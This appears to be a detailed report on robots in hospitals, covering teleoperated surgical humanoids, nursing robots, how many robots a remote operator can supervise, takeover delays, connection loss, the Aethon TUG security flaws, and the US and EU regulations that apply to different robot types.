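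One senior surgeon then used the remotely operated humanoid to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. Excluding pauses, the surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. Neither operation required a switch to conventional surgery, and the team controlled minor bleeding and a small bile leak in the second. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second, partly because its base drifted and the animal's breathing moved the ports. The robot also overheated at times, and its limited strength and reach forced frequent repositioning.

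UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, presents the results more favourably than the paper does. It describes one of the operations as the work of two humanoids side by side. According to the paper, a second humanoid held the camera and pulled tissue aside only briefly during the first operation, and a person did most of the assisting in both operations. The announcement also quotes one of the surgeons, Shanglei Liu, as calling the humanoid just as precise as a specialised surgical robot, but the bench tests and the peg test contradict this. The four team members who rated the humanoid's readiness for clinical use gave it an average of 2.5 out of 5.

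In the pig operations, the humanoid separated the tissue and freed the gallbladder from the liver, while a person placed the clips by hand because no suitable clip applier was available. SRT-H automates the clipping phase of the same procedure. Clipping took three to four minutes, and freeing the gallbladder took 23 to 32. Even if SRT-H became as fast as a surgeon, automating clipping alone would save little of the surgeon's time, and none if the surgeon had to watch throughout.

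Michael Yip, who leads the project's engineering, wants to develop an autonomous surgical assistant. Recordings from the humanoid could help train one, but the robot's inaccuracy could be a problem. In Yee and colleagues' simulations, a 2.7-millimetre error in the recorded depth made most lifts fail. A surgeon who sees the instrument drift can compensate without thinking, but a policy trained on badly measured movements may reproduce the error.

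### RHP Friends: planned transfers and unplanned problems

RHP Friends, a nursing humanoid developed by Kawasaki Heavy Industries with French and Japanese research institutes, uses remote operation for tasks its software can't handle. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (Benallegue, Lorthioir and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration in which the robot moved a person from a bed to a wheelchair by itself. An operator took control through a headset when the robot was unexpectedly asked to operate a circuit breaker. The team gave this demonstration three times a day for three days at a robot exhibition in 2023.

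RHP Friends, which weighs 54 kilograms, pushes a commercial lifting device rather than lifting patients with its own arms. The device supports people weighing up to 100 kilograms while they lean forward on it. ROBEAR, an earlier Japanese robot that lifted patients itself, weighed 140 kilograms and was 80 centimetres wide, too wide for many doors. A light humanoid can therefore do heavy work if a suitable tool is already available.

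Engineers designed the transfer step by step instead of training the robot on recordings. They measured in advance how hard the robot must push with different people on the device and planned its route through a series of points. The person on the device blocks much of the camera's view, so the robot works out its position from the bed, which stays still. They added an extra handrail to keep the robot's arm away from the person's face.

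The patient or a human monitor requests remote control, and the software then switches control programs in real time. The software does not detect unusual situations, so someone has to notice the problem first. The demonstration was also easier than a rescue during a transfer, because the circuit breaker task was separate from the transfer. If the robot stopped with a frail person hanging from the lifting device, the operator would have to continue a movement they had not started, or a nurse would have to come.

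Recordings of the operator's work could later train RHP Friends to operate circuit breakers too. But unusual problems rarely repeat, so they provide few demonstrations of any one task. Robots that learn from demonstration are likely to take over the operator's most common jobs first and leave the rare and difficult ones to a person.

### The robots that US hospitals can already buy

The research systems are much more autonomous than most surgical robots on the market. Lee and colleagues put 42 of the 49 cleared robots they reviewed at Level 1, the lowest level on their scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, puts most commercial systems at Level 0, which is consistent with that finding because Lee and colleagues' scale has no Level 0.

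A surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci, but seven of the 49 cleared robots had some autonomy. Science Friday's introduction to the Krieger interview therefore slightly overstates surgeons' control when it says that a surgeon controls every movement of every surgical robot in US operating rooms.

These seven provide little precedent for SRT-H. A robot that mills bone to a plan can rely on a scan taken before the operation because bone keeps its shape, whereas a gallbladder changes shape as soon as the forceps pull on it. Lee and colleagues place the bone-milling robot at Level 3. SRT-H's developers describe its autonomy as "step-level", which is roughly Level 2 on Yang and colleagues' scale. By level alone, SRT-H would rank below the bone robot, although its task is less predictable and arguably harder to automate safely.

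### A staged route into the operating room

Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, think humanoids should begin with the work around an operation. They propose this order:

| Step | What the robot does | What the developers check |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Recognises, grasps and hands over objects | The share of objects it places correctly, or a simple pass or fail |
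| Varied settings | Works in simulations, homes and care settings | Whether its skills carry over to new places |
| Mock operating room | Works in a realistic room without a patient | Whether it understands instructions and, separately, whether it carries them out |
| Stage 1 | Cleans and prepares rooms between operations | Safety thresholds fixed in advance |
| Stage 2 | Does work of scrub and circulating nurses, closer to the sterile area | Further thresholds for the added risk and autonomy |

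A scrub nurse prepares instruments and hands them to the surgeon, while a circulating nurse fetches supplies and runs equipment outside the sterile area. Kernbach and colleagues also suggest that hospitals could fairly quickly introduce robots to restock supplies. They exclude high-risk surgical work until robots have succeeded in all the earlier stages.

The separate scores in the mock operating room are useful because they distinguish a robot that brings the wrong clamp from one that drops the right clamp, which a single success rate would not. The thresholds would work as stage gates, but the paper does not appear to give numbers for them. Its examples show that robots still fail often. In one set of household tests, better training raised success at placing objects from 32% to 71%.

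It would be safer to rank deployment settings by who is within reach of the robot than by the type of building. Kernbach and colleagues describe homes and care settings as a lower-risk place to gain experience, which is reasonable for putting away laundry in an empty room, but not for work next to a frail resident who could break a hip if a humanoid fell on them. An operating room at least has trained staff who know where the robot is.

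They also argue that software is now the main obstacle, because remote operation has shown that humanoid bodies can do surgical work. But Liang and colleagues found serious physical problems that better software would not solve. Their robot's arms were weak and had a short reach, it overheated, and its base drifted. It was also not properly sterile. The team put gloves over its arms, and commercial humanoids have no parts that a hospital can sterilise with steam.

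Paone (2026), in *The humanoid robots are coming … to the perioperative suite?*, reports that the American hospital group AdventHealth and the company PeritasAI plan to explore humanoid robots that assist before, during and after surgery. The announcement gives no results.

### Humanoids or specialised machines?

Supporters of humanoids argue that hospitals can't buy a separate robot for every small job. One humanoid could hold a camera during an operation, fetch supplies afterwards and clean the room, using the same drawers, pedals and touchscreens as the staff. It could also be cheaper and easier to install, which could matter most in small or remote hospitals. Kernbach and colleagues mention models advertised at $16,000, and UC San Diego's robots weigh 60 pounds each, compared with about 1,800 pounds for a specialised surgical system.

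UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now* summarises another of Yip's arguments, that a surgical robot shaped like a humanoid could learn from the large amounts of training data industry is producing for humanoids with arms and hands. Surgical recordings, by contrast, are expensive to collect and raise privacy problems. The rabbit study supports part of this argument. Yee and colleagues found that an image model trained on general pictures cut unsafe behaviour in simulation about tenfold compared with a standard one, while a model trained on surgical images brought no benefit. But besides recognising what is in an image, their policy had to learn how to move, and it still needed recordings from live rabbits for that. Warehouse data contains no information about how hard to pull on an appendix.

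Specialised machines have the strongest case where precision or stability matters most. The da Vinci fixes its pivot point mechanically, while the humanoid had to keep recalculating it. A machine on wheels can't lose its balance as a walking robot can, and Kernbach and colleagues accept that hospitals may do better with wheels at first. Specialised robots have also achieved measurable results in narrow jobs. One instrument-handling robot, Quirubot, recognised 27 instruments with average accuracies above 98% and interpreted 94.2% of spoken commands correctly. That leaves errors in about one command in 17, but a hospital can test a robot that handles 27 instruments and a fixed list of commands far more thoroughly than one meant to do anything a nurse might ask.

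A humanoid's low purchase price is also only part of its cost. UC San Diego's robots needed special adapters, a surgeon, a bedside assistant and engineers to recalibrate them. A cheap robot that occupies an operating room for an extra hour may cost more overall than an expensive one that doesn't. The humanoid's legs were of little use at the operating table, where it stood in a safety harness and its base drifted. Legs would be more useful for fetching supplies, although the wheeled robot Moxi already does this without them.

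Hospitals may be able to avoid both the cost of a fully specialised system and the risk of a fall by using general-purpose robot arms with standard surgical instruments, as the rabbit study did. Such arms are not yet dependable either. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms and a Separable Articulated Distal Interface* (2026), a veterinarian used general-purpose arms to dissect the gallbladder of a live pig by remote control. Partway through the 32-minute session, the console stopped receiving data on the arms' state, and the veterinarian had to wait 3.7 minutes while the team restarted the software. The paper's movement analysis excludes this interval, which is reasonable for measuring how smoothly the arms follow a hand, but the interruption may be the most important part of the session for judging whether the system is safe to use on a patient.

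## Remote supervision: staffing, takeover and loss of connection

The veterinarian whose console failed during a pig operation had one robot to manage and a team that could restart the software. A hospital that wants remote supervision to save labour needs one person to look after several robots, usually from another room or city. How many robots that person can support depends on how often the robots need help, how quickly the person can take over, and what the robots do when nobody responds.

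Little of the evidence comes from hospitals. Most of the experiments used remotely driven cars and trucks, drones or simulated robots. They show which problems a hospital should expect, but not how large those problems would be on a ward.

### Robots per operator

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate. It depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. *Interaction time* is how long the person spends on the robot each time it needs them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

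fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a delivery robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help ten other robots while it works. The fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is therefore 20/2 + 1 = 11.

An operator could support 11 robots only if they got stuck in turn, one every two minutes. Real robots get stuck at random. Each robot needs help for two minutes in every 22, so at any moment the chance that it needs help is 1/11. If the calls are independent, the chance that two or more of the 11 need help at once is:

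1 − (10/11)¹¹ − 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

With three robots, the chance is only about 2%.

Both figures are optimistic, because they assume that every robot gets help immediately. With a single operator, the second robot has to wait, and a third may get stuck in the meantime. A standard queueing formula, designed for machines that share one repairer, takes this into account. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, it gives these results:

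| Robots | Two or more need help at once, if help is immediate | Average wait with one operator | Calls that find the operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 24 seconds | 18% |
| 6 | 10% | 1 minute 17 seconds | 44% |
| 11 | 26% | 4 minutes 17 seconds | 79% |

With 11 robots, only about eight would be working at any one time. Real waits could be even longer, because calls in a hospital are not independent. A broken lift or a Wi-Fi fault can stop several robots within minutes.

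Before deciding on staffing, a hospital should measure how often its own robots need attention and how long each interaction takes. *FleetScape* (2026) does this for drones, using a version of the formula in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which divides the average time between calls by the interaction time. In pilot studies, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. A manual takeover took 38 seconds, including five for the pilot to grasp the situation, and replanning a route took 51. Half of the calls were to launch a recharged drone, which took about five seconds. These figures give a fan-out of nine to 12 drones per pilot. For a hospital robot, the interaction time should also include any help from ward staff, such as the nurses who free Moxi, or the fan-out will be overestimated.

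*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one operator would be with ten laboratory robots that practise handling objects. In the most demanding task, which used a test tube, a single robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten would occupy the operator for 31% of the time on average. But the paper warns that this average doesn't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait. It suggests pausing only the robot that needs help while the others continue, which works if the robot is in a safe state when it pauses.

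The same robot can have different neglect times. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) relates the number of robots a person can manage to the robots' autonomy and the design of the operator's interface. In a hospital, neglect time also depends on the task. A bed robot that can safely go unwatched for 20 minutes when empty may need constant attention when carrying a patient. If an operator has to listen to everything Robin says to a child, the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one, however good the software is.

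### Spare capacity for urgent calls

For urgent tasks, the hospital has to plan for the longest acceptable wait instead of the average one. A robot carrying linen can wait four minutes for help, but a patient on oxygen in a stalled lift may not be able to. Even with three robots, the operator would be busy when nearly one call in five came in. The US limit of three Aletta robots per supervisor leaves some spare time for responding to calls, although loading and cleaning take up part of it.

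One solution is to let urgent calls interrupt routine ones. Suppose two of the 11 robots are moving patients and the rest are carrying supplies. If the operator can leave a supply robot at any moment, an urgent call has to wait only when both patient robots need help at once, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each call were answered immediately. The supply robots would have to be able to stay safely where they are when the operator leaves them. Patients who could not tolerate even that small risk of delay would still need a second operator.

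Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested how people handle simultaneous requests for help. Their 23 participants, none with experience of remote control, guided simulated cars through road works. One to four cars requested help at once, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. As the number of requests rose, participants missed more of them and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload rating rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale.

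Participants could give instructions by choosing one of several routes that the software suggested, placing points on a map, or drawing the whole route with a mouse. They rated choosing a suggested route as the least work, with an average of 6.1 compared with 9.7 for drawing, and participants who drew routes missed far more requests when there were four cars. A hospital robot that suggests two ways round a blocked corridor could therefore shorten the interaction time and raise the fan-out. Suggestions would help less when the software can't find a good route, which may be why the robot needed help.

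### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a robot carrying blood samples finds a bed blocking the corridor. Someone or something first has to *detect* the problem, for example software that registers no progress for ten seconds. An *alert* then has to reach the operator, who opens the camera view to *understand* the situation and sees that a porter has left the bed there. The operator *decides* whether to wait, send the robot another way or steer it round the bed. Finally they *act*, and the robot has to receive and carry out the command. A delay at any step delays the takeover, so it can be slow even on a fast network if the operator is looking at another screen.

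There is no standard figure for how long a takeover takes. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites an analysis of 520 takeovers by drivers in automated cars. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A remote operator may need longer, because they can't feel the vehicle move and may know nothing about the last few minutes of its journey.

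### What distraction costs

*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports an experiment with a real 40-tonne truck that drove itself between a logistics company and a Nissan factory in north-east England. When the truck reached the limits of its software, it stopped and requested a remote driver. At certain points it also needed the driver to decide whether it should continue. The remote driver watched the truck constantly in one condition and read on a tablet until a request came in the other.

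Drivers who had been watching first moved or spoke after 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 seconds for those who had been reading. They made the decision or began to drive after 6.1 seconds, compared with 10.3. Reading delayed the first response by more than it delayed the decision, so the lost time came before the first response, partly because drivers had to put the tablet down. Few trained remote drivers were available for the study, so individual habits may have influenced the averages.

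An operator helping one robot is at least as distracted from the others as someone reading a tablet. A hospital can't count on a remote operator to prevent collisions, because four extra seconds matter a great deal when a robot is about to hit someone, even though they hardly matter when it is waiting beside a parked bed.

### Watching several robots at once

For *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), researchers at Coventry University had 24 participants watch three, five, seven or nine simulated self-driving cars for 15 minutes at a time. Participants only had to decide which cars needed help, and a separate operator would then have taken over. They were most aware of the situation with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they often called for help for cars that didn't need it.

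The results for nine cars are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, participants could temporarily manage nine without a significant loss of performance. But Coventry University's announcement, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), states that performance dropped considerably at nine. It also gives an average response time of 13 seconds. Five would be a better starting point than nine for a hospital's own tests.

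Hospitals can't use these numbers to set staffing for a night shift. The trials lasted 15 minutes, and each car had a problem that might need help about once every ten minutes. Someone watching five cars therefore had one about every two minutes, which is enough to keep a person alert. If five hospital robots each needed help once a day, the operator would have hours with nothing to do, and lapses of attention would probably become a bigger problem than overload. As the robots improve and calls become rarer, the operator may be more likely to have stopped watching when one comes.

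### When operators trust the robot's own report

The same experiment also tested how messages from the cars affected participants (Bogg and Birrell, 2026, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*). The border round a car's video normally turned amber once the car had stood still for ten seconds. For one of the cars, the researchers left this alert out of the last event in each trial. Without it, participants intervened more often, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems.

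Bogg and Birrell suggest that the alert reassured people that the car had detected the delay. This reduced unnecessary interventions but also made participants less likely to step in when they should have. The alert was missing only in the final event, so something else about the end of a trial may have contributed.

The text messages had an even stronger effect. Participants helped 92% of the time when the message requested it and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Following the messages is efficient if they are accurate, and these percentages alone don't prove overreliance, because most of the cars that didn't request help probably didn't need it. But an operator who nearly always follows the robot's reports will catch few of its mistakes. If a hospital robot has trapped someone in a corner but reports that it is waiting for a lift, the operator may not check on it.

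Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car should confirm when everything is going to plan and send no message when it is unsure, since silence prompts people to look. This would be risky in a hospital with patchy Wi-Fi, where silence could also mean the robot has lost its connection. A separate "unsure" message would avoid the confusion. The hospital could also test its operators by occasionally sending a false "all is well" from a robot in a safe place and recording how many notice.

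### Experience changes the number of interventions

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded journeys, in which the robot got stuck at a point the researchers had chosen. Participants could step in once per journey by giving the robot a new place to go. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence about novices.

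Intervention rates used to judge a robot may also reflect its operators' experience. If a hospital's operators are all new in January and experienced by June, interventions may fall even though the software has not changed. The hospital should record who was supervising, and it could replay old incidents to new and experienced operators to measure the effect of experience.

Operators also need to practise the last step, taking the controls. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) covers 25 trainees who drove cars remotely on public roads in Las Vegas. Hans works for Vay, which runs the remote-driving service. A safety driver sat in each car and corrected the trainees' mistakes 183 times in 14,292 kilometres, or about once every three and a half hours of driving. Damage to the car was likely in only two of these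 cases.

Corrections fell steeply as trainees gained experience, then levelled off after 400 to 500 kilometres, or about 20 hours at their average speed. Of 19 remote drivers surveyed, 58% named braking as a challenge, partly because they couldn't feel the car slow down. Equipment that imitates this feeling may not help at hospital speeds. DLR's *Remote Driving* (2025) describes a study by the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology in which motion feedback had no measurable benefit in slow driving.

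All the trainees drove in daylight and dry weather, so even these figures come from easy conditions. A hospital could copy the training method by having someone walk beside the robot with a stop button during an operator's first 20 hours. Operators would also need regular practice afterwards, because they rarely have to take over when the software works well.

### Delay

Darvish and colleagues name three network problems that make remote control harder: delay, lost packets (pieces of data that never arrive) and limited bandwidth, which restricts how much video the robot can send. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured the delay on a real remotely driven car. A picture took 202 milliseconds to get from the camera to the operator's screen, while a signal took 47 milliseconds to cross the network and return. Most of the delay came from the camera,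 the video processing and the screen, so a faster network would have removed little of it.

At one metre per second, a robot with the same delay moves 20 centimetres before the operator sees what was in front of it. If the operator reacts in half a second and the command takes another 24 milliseconds to arrive, the robot travels about 73 centimetres before it starts to brake. A patient can step out of a doorway closer than that, so the robot has to detect people and brake by itself, even when a person is steering.

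Software can hide some of the delay. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, tested a predictive display, which shows where the vehicle should be now instead of where it was when the camera took the picture. Such a display can predict the robot's own movement fairly well from the commands sent to it, but it can't predict that someone is about to open a door.

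Delay is less dangerous when nothing moves unless the operator moves it. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators used a robot to steer a guidewire, a thin wire that leads instruments through blood vessels, over local, simulated and real remote connections. They reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a robot malfunction caused the one failure. Median one-way delays were as high as 392 milliseconds for commands and 523 for video.

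However, success rates alone may not show the effect of a connection. Over the real remote connection, the operators took a median of 110.5 seconds, about 14 seconds longer than over a simulated connection with nearly the same delay. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only nine attempts over the real connection, but it is still a reason to test a remote service on the network it will use.

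### When the connection fails

The effect of a lost connection depends on who is in control of the robot. If a person is steering, the robot has to bring itself to a safe state, as Robin does by stopping. A robot under supervised autonomy can carry on, as Moxi 2.0 does, but its remote supervisor can no longer help, so it should avoid starting anything it might need help to finish, such as entering a lift.

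The robot also has to detect a lost connection. Engineers usually have the operator's computer send a short signal at regular intervals, and the robot treats the connection as lost if the signal stops for too long. With a limit of half a second, a robot moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres before it reacts. A shorter limit reduces that distance but causes more needless stops, and a person may have to resolve each one. One compromise is for the robot to slow down after a brief gap in the signal and stop only after a longer one.

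A slow connection can be more dangerous than a lost one, because delayed video still looks live. The cars that Hans and Adamy studied show the current delay on the driver's screen. If the delay passes a set limit, the system can restrict what the car does or bring it to a lower-risk state. A hospital robot should do the same, with a stricter limit near patients. When the connection returns, the robot should discard any commands that arrive late and wait for the operator to confirm what it should do, because the corridor may have changed.

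The operations centre should treat the loss of a robot's signal as a request for help and phone the ward, while the robot attracts attention with a light and a spoken message. If a Wi-Fi fault cuts off six robots, all six will need checking at once, and a rota based on average demand will provide too few staff.

### Who does what when a robot can't continue

The robot, the people nearby and the remote operator are each suited to different parts of the fallback. An emergency stop adds protection only against harm from the robot's movement.

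| | What to rely on it for | What not to rely on it for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Detecting people, braking, reaching a safe state and sounding a local alarm, all without the network | Recognising that a patient is getting worse |
| Nearby staff | Caring for the patient, pressing the emergency stop and moving the robot | Arriving at once on a busy ward or at night |
| Remote operator | Finding the cause, choosing a route, restarting the software and calling the right person | Preventing a collision, or helping when the connection is down |
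| Emergency stop | Stopping movement quickly | Leaving the patient safe |

The emergency stop should be a physical button on the robot that works without a network. A remote stop button is a useful extra, but it may fail when it is needed because the connection has dropped. Only someone who can see the robot and the patient directly should release the stop, because a camera may not show a hand caught under a bed rail.

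Either the remote operator or someone on site could handle some problems. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants shared responsibility for one robot. One participant acted as the remote operator at a screen, and the other was on site with a headset that displayed the robot's status. Both had other work, which they had to pause whenever the robot assigned them a failure. Adaptive software that chose who handled each failure significantly shortened task completion time and divided the recovery work between the two.

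The software in the experiment tried to balance two people's workloads. A hospital would need a different rule, because taking a nurse away from a patient to restart a robot is more serious than interrupting a remote operator. The operator should therefore handle every problem that doesn't need physical intervention, even if the nurse could solve it faster. For problems that do, each shift needs a named person, preferably a porter or technician, with time set aside to respond.

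### The security flaws in Aethon's TUG robots

An intruder can misuse a robot through the same connection an operator uses to help it. Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines and supplies around hospitals, and a central server in the hospital controls them. In April 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on five flaws that the security company Cynerio had found in that server.

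Flaws in the server for Aethon's TUG hospital robots could have let an intruder take full control of the robots' functions, stop the system from working or obtain sensitive information, according to CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*. CISA rated the most serious flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *JekyllBot:5 Flaws Let Attackers Take Control of Aethon TUG Hospital Robots* notes that such an attack could have delayed medicines and laboratory samples, so an intruder could have harmed patients even without a collision.

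Aethon corrected the flaws in Version 24 of the server software and checked that every site using the robots had an active firewall and up-to-date software. HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, passed the warning on to hospitals in its *ICS Advisory* (2022). CISA knew of no public attack methods aimed at these flaws, but that doesn't prove that nobody ever used them.

The case shows a drawback of high fan-out. If one operator can direct 11 robots through a server, an intruder who gains the operator's access can direct all 11 too. Each robot should therefore run its own speed and force limits, person detection and emergency stop, and no remote command should be able to switch them off. An operator's account should give access only to the robots that person is supervising.

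CISA's general advice is to keep control systems off the public internet and separate them from the rest of an organisation's network. This is harder when the operators work for the robot's maker in another city, because the hospital has to give them remote access. CISA recommends secure methods such as a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection between the two sites, but warns that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it. The hospital's security therefore depends partly on the operator's computer, and the contract should state who keeps that computer updated and who reports a break-in.

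During a cyberattack, the safest response may be to disconnect the whole fleet. A hospital can do that without hesitation only if it has already practised working without the connection, its robots stop in safe places, and it has enough staff to carry urgent medicines by hand.

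## Which laws and standards apply

A hospital robot's legal status depends mainly on its *intended use*, the purpose its maker declares, and much less on how autonomous it is. A robot that tells jokes isn't a medical device, but it becomes one if its maker adds a pulse sensor and sells it as a way for nurses to monitor patients.

In the United States, the rules depend mainly on whether the robot is a medical device, which would put it under the FDA's authority. In the European Union, three sets of rules can apply to the same robot. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers products with a medical purpose, machinery law covers the physical hazards of most things with a motor, and the AI Act adds requirements for some software. The table applies these rules to four robots.

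| Robot | United States | European Union | Evidence needed before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply carrier | Not a medical device | Machinery | The maker's own risk assessment and tests, with an outside check in the EU for some learned safety functions |
| Companion | Not a device, or a wellness product that the FDA leaves alone | Machinery, with AI Act duties for the conversation and any emotion recognition | Much the same as for the carrier, and no proof that it helps patients |
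| Companion that measures vital signs for the medical team | Medical device, probably class II | Medical device, class IIa or IIb | Accuracy compared with a reference instrument, plus electrical and software safety |
| Blood-drawing robot | Medical device, class II | Medical device, at least class IIa | Clinical data on success and harm, plus everything in the row above |

### The supply carrier

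The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), its guidance on low-risk products, quotes the legal definition of a device, which includes any machine intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A robot like Moxi that carries a blood sample to the laboratory has none of these purposes, although the laboratory's test does, so the FDA doesn't review the robot before a hospital buys it. Federal workplace law requires the hospital to protect its staff, but not its patients, from recognised hazards.

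The MDR's definition also requires a medical purpose, so in Europe the carrier is machinery, not a medical device. As of December 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but the EU later corrected the date, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions.

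Under both laws, the maker of an ordinary machine assesses the risks and declares for itself that the machine complies. The new Regulation requires an outside body to check safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A carrier that detects people with a conventional laser scanner does not need this check. It is less clear whether a model that the maker trained once and then froze needs it.

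The Machinery Regulation also requires an autonomous mobile machine to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a person and alerts them to danger. Through this function, the person may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate while the function is inactive. Moxi 2.0 can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi, so a European version might need its mobile-network backup to work everywhere in the building. Steering a robot round a parked bed seems to go beyond what the supervisory function allows, so the maker would probably have to meet the separate requirements for remote driving.

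The AI Act will affect machinery indirectly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products that follow their own sector's law. The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

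### The companion

A robot that keeps children company has no medical purpose as long as its maker claims only that it provides company. The American definition of a medical device could still cover it, because calming a child could count as affecting a function of the body. The FDA's wellness policy resolves most such cases, since the agency doesn't intend to examine low-risk products meant only for general wellness.

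A product isn't low-risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. A talking robot on wheels is probably low-risk, although someone could argue that it needs specific controls because a bad reply could endanger a suicidal teenager.

The maker's claims matter just as much. The FDA accepts a claim that a product promotes relaxation or helps manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. Expper's claim that Robin lowered children's stress could fit the policy, but a claim that Robin treats depression could not. The company's publicity has called Robin a "therapeutic" robot, which is riskier. The agency expects advertising to stay within the stated intended use, so a maker can't rely on cautious wording in the manual if it advertises the robot as a treatment.

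Under the general wellness policy, the exemption for a robot's software is firmer than the one for its hardware. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Congress excluded wellness software from the definition of a device, but wellness hardware depends on the FDA's choice not to enforce the rules. The agency could reverse that choice without a new law. A hospital also can't treat the exemption as evidence of quality because, according to the guidance, it doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

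In Europe, the companion is machinery, but the AI Act applies to it directly because it holds conversations. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), users must be told, since 2 August 2026, when they are interacting with an AI system. This duty would require the maker to tell a child's family that software is talking, but not that a remote operator sometimes takes over. Data-protection law may require the hospital to disclose who receives the child's personal data, but that is less direct than telling the family who is speaking.

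Robin also estimates a child's emotion from their face. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses whose rules apply from 2 December 2027. A companion robot with this feature in Europe would then need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, even though it isn't a medical device. The Act already bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with limited exceptions, so a robot that reads nurses' faces or visits a hospital classroom could be illegal. A maker could avoid these rules by removing the feature.

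### The companion that measures vital signs

Expper wants Robin to measure vital signs and send them to the medical team. The FDA's guidance allows some wellness products to estimate heart rate or blood oxygen with non-invasive sensors, but excludes products that report such values for screening, diagnosis, monitoring or alerting in medical care.

The same sensor could therefore count as a medical device or not, depending on how its readings are used. A heart-rate reading can be part of a game when Robin shows a child how their heart speeds up after a dance, but it is a medical measurement when Robin sends it to a nurse who is watching for infection. Similar monitors in the US are mostly class II, so the maker would probably use the 510(k) route and compare Robin with one of them. The main evidence would be a comparison of Robin's readings with those of a reference instrument, taken from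 the children it is meant to measure. Tests on healthy adults sitting still would be poor evidence of its accuracy on feverish children who keep moving.

Under the MDR, a device for monitoring vital processes is normally class IIa, but it is class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Routine temperature checks would fit class IIa, and monitoring a child's breathing after surgery would fit class IIb. Before a device in either class is sold, a *notified body* (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) must check the maker's evidence.

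Approval of the sensor wouldn't cover Robin's conversation. When a product has both medical and non-medical functions, the FDA reviews the non-medical ones mainly for their effect on the medical ones. It might check whether a dance game interferes with the pulse reading, but not whether Robin's jokes are suitable for a grieving child, so a hospital that advertised an "FDA-cleared companion" would mislead families.

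Hospitals can also create problems by using a robot for something its maker never intended. If nurses rely on the pulse shown in the dance game, for example, they are making clinical decisions with an instrument that nobody has tested for that purpose. Under the AI Act, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can take on the maker's legal duties. The amended Act requires the original maker to help with documents and testing, unless the maker clearly ruled out such a change. Hospitals should check the contract for a clause ruling it out before using a robot for a new purpose.

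### The blood-drawing robot

A blood-drawing robot does not qualify as a wellness product under FDA guidance, which excludes even an athletic-training product that draws blood from a vein, because it pierces the skin and could transmit infection. Aletta is a class II device in the US following the De Novo decision described earlier. In the EU, its needle puts it in at least class IIa, so a notified body has to assess it.

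A medical device that is also a machine must still meet the requirements of machinery law where these are more specific than the MDR's own. For Aletta, these could include requirements for the moving arm that the MDR covers only in general terms.

A medical device that uses AI for its main function or for safety is high-risk under the AI Act if it needs a notified body's assessment. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for these products to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. The main dates for hospital robots are now:

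| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell users that they are interacting with AI |
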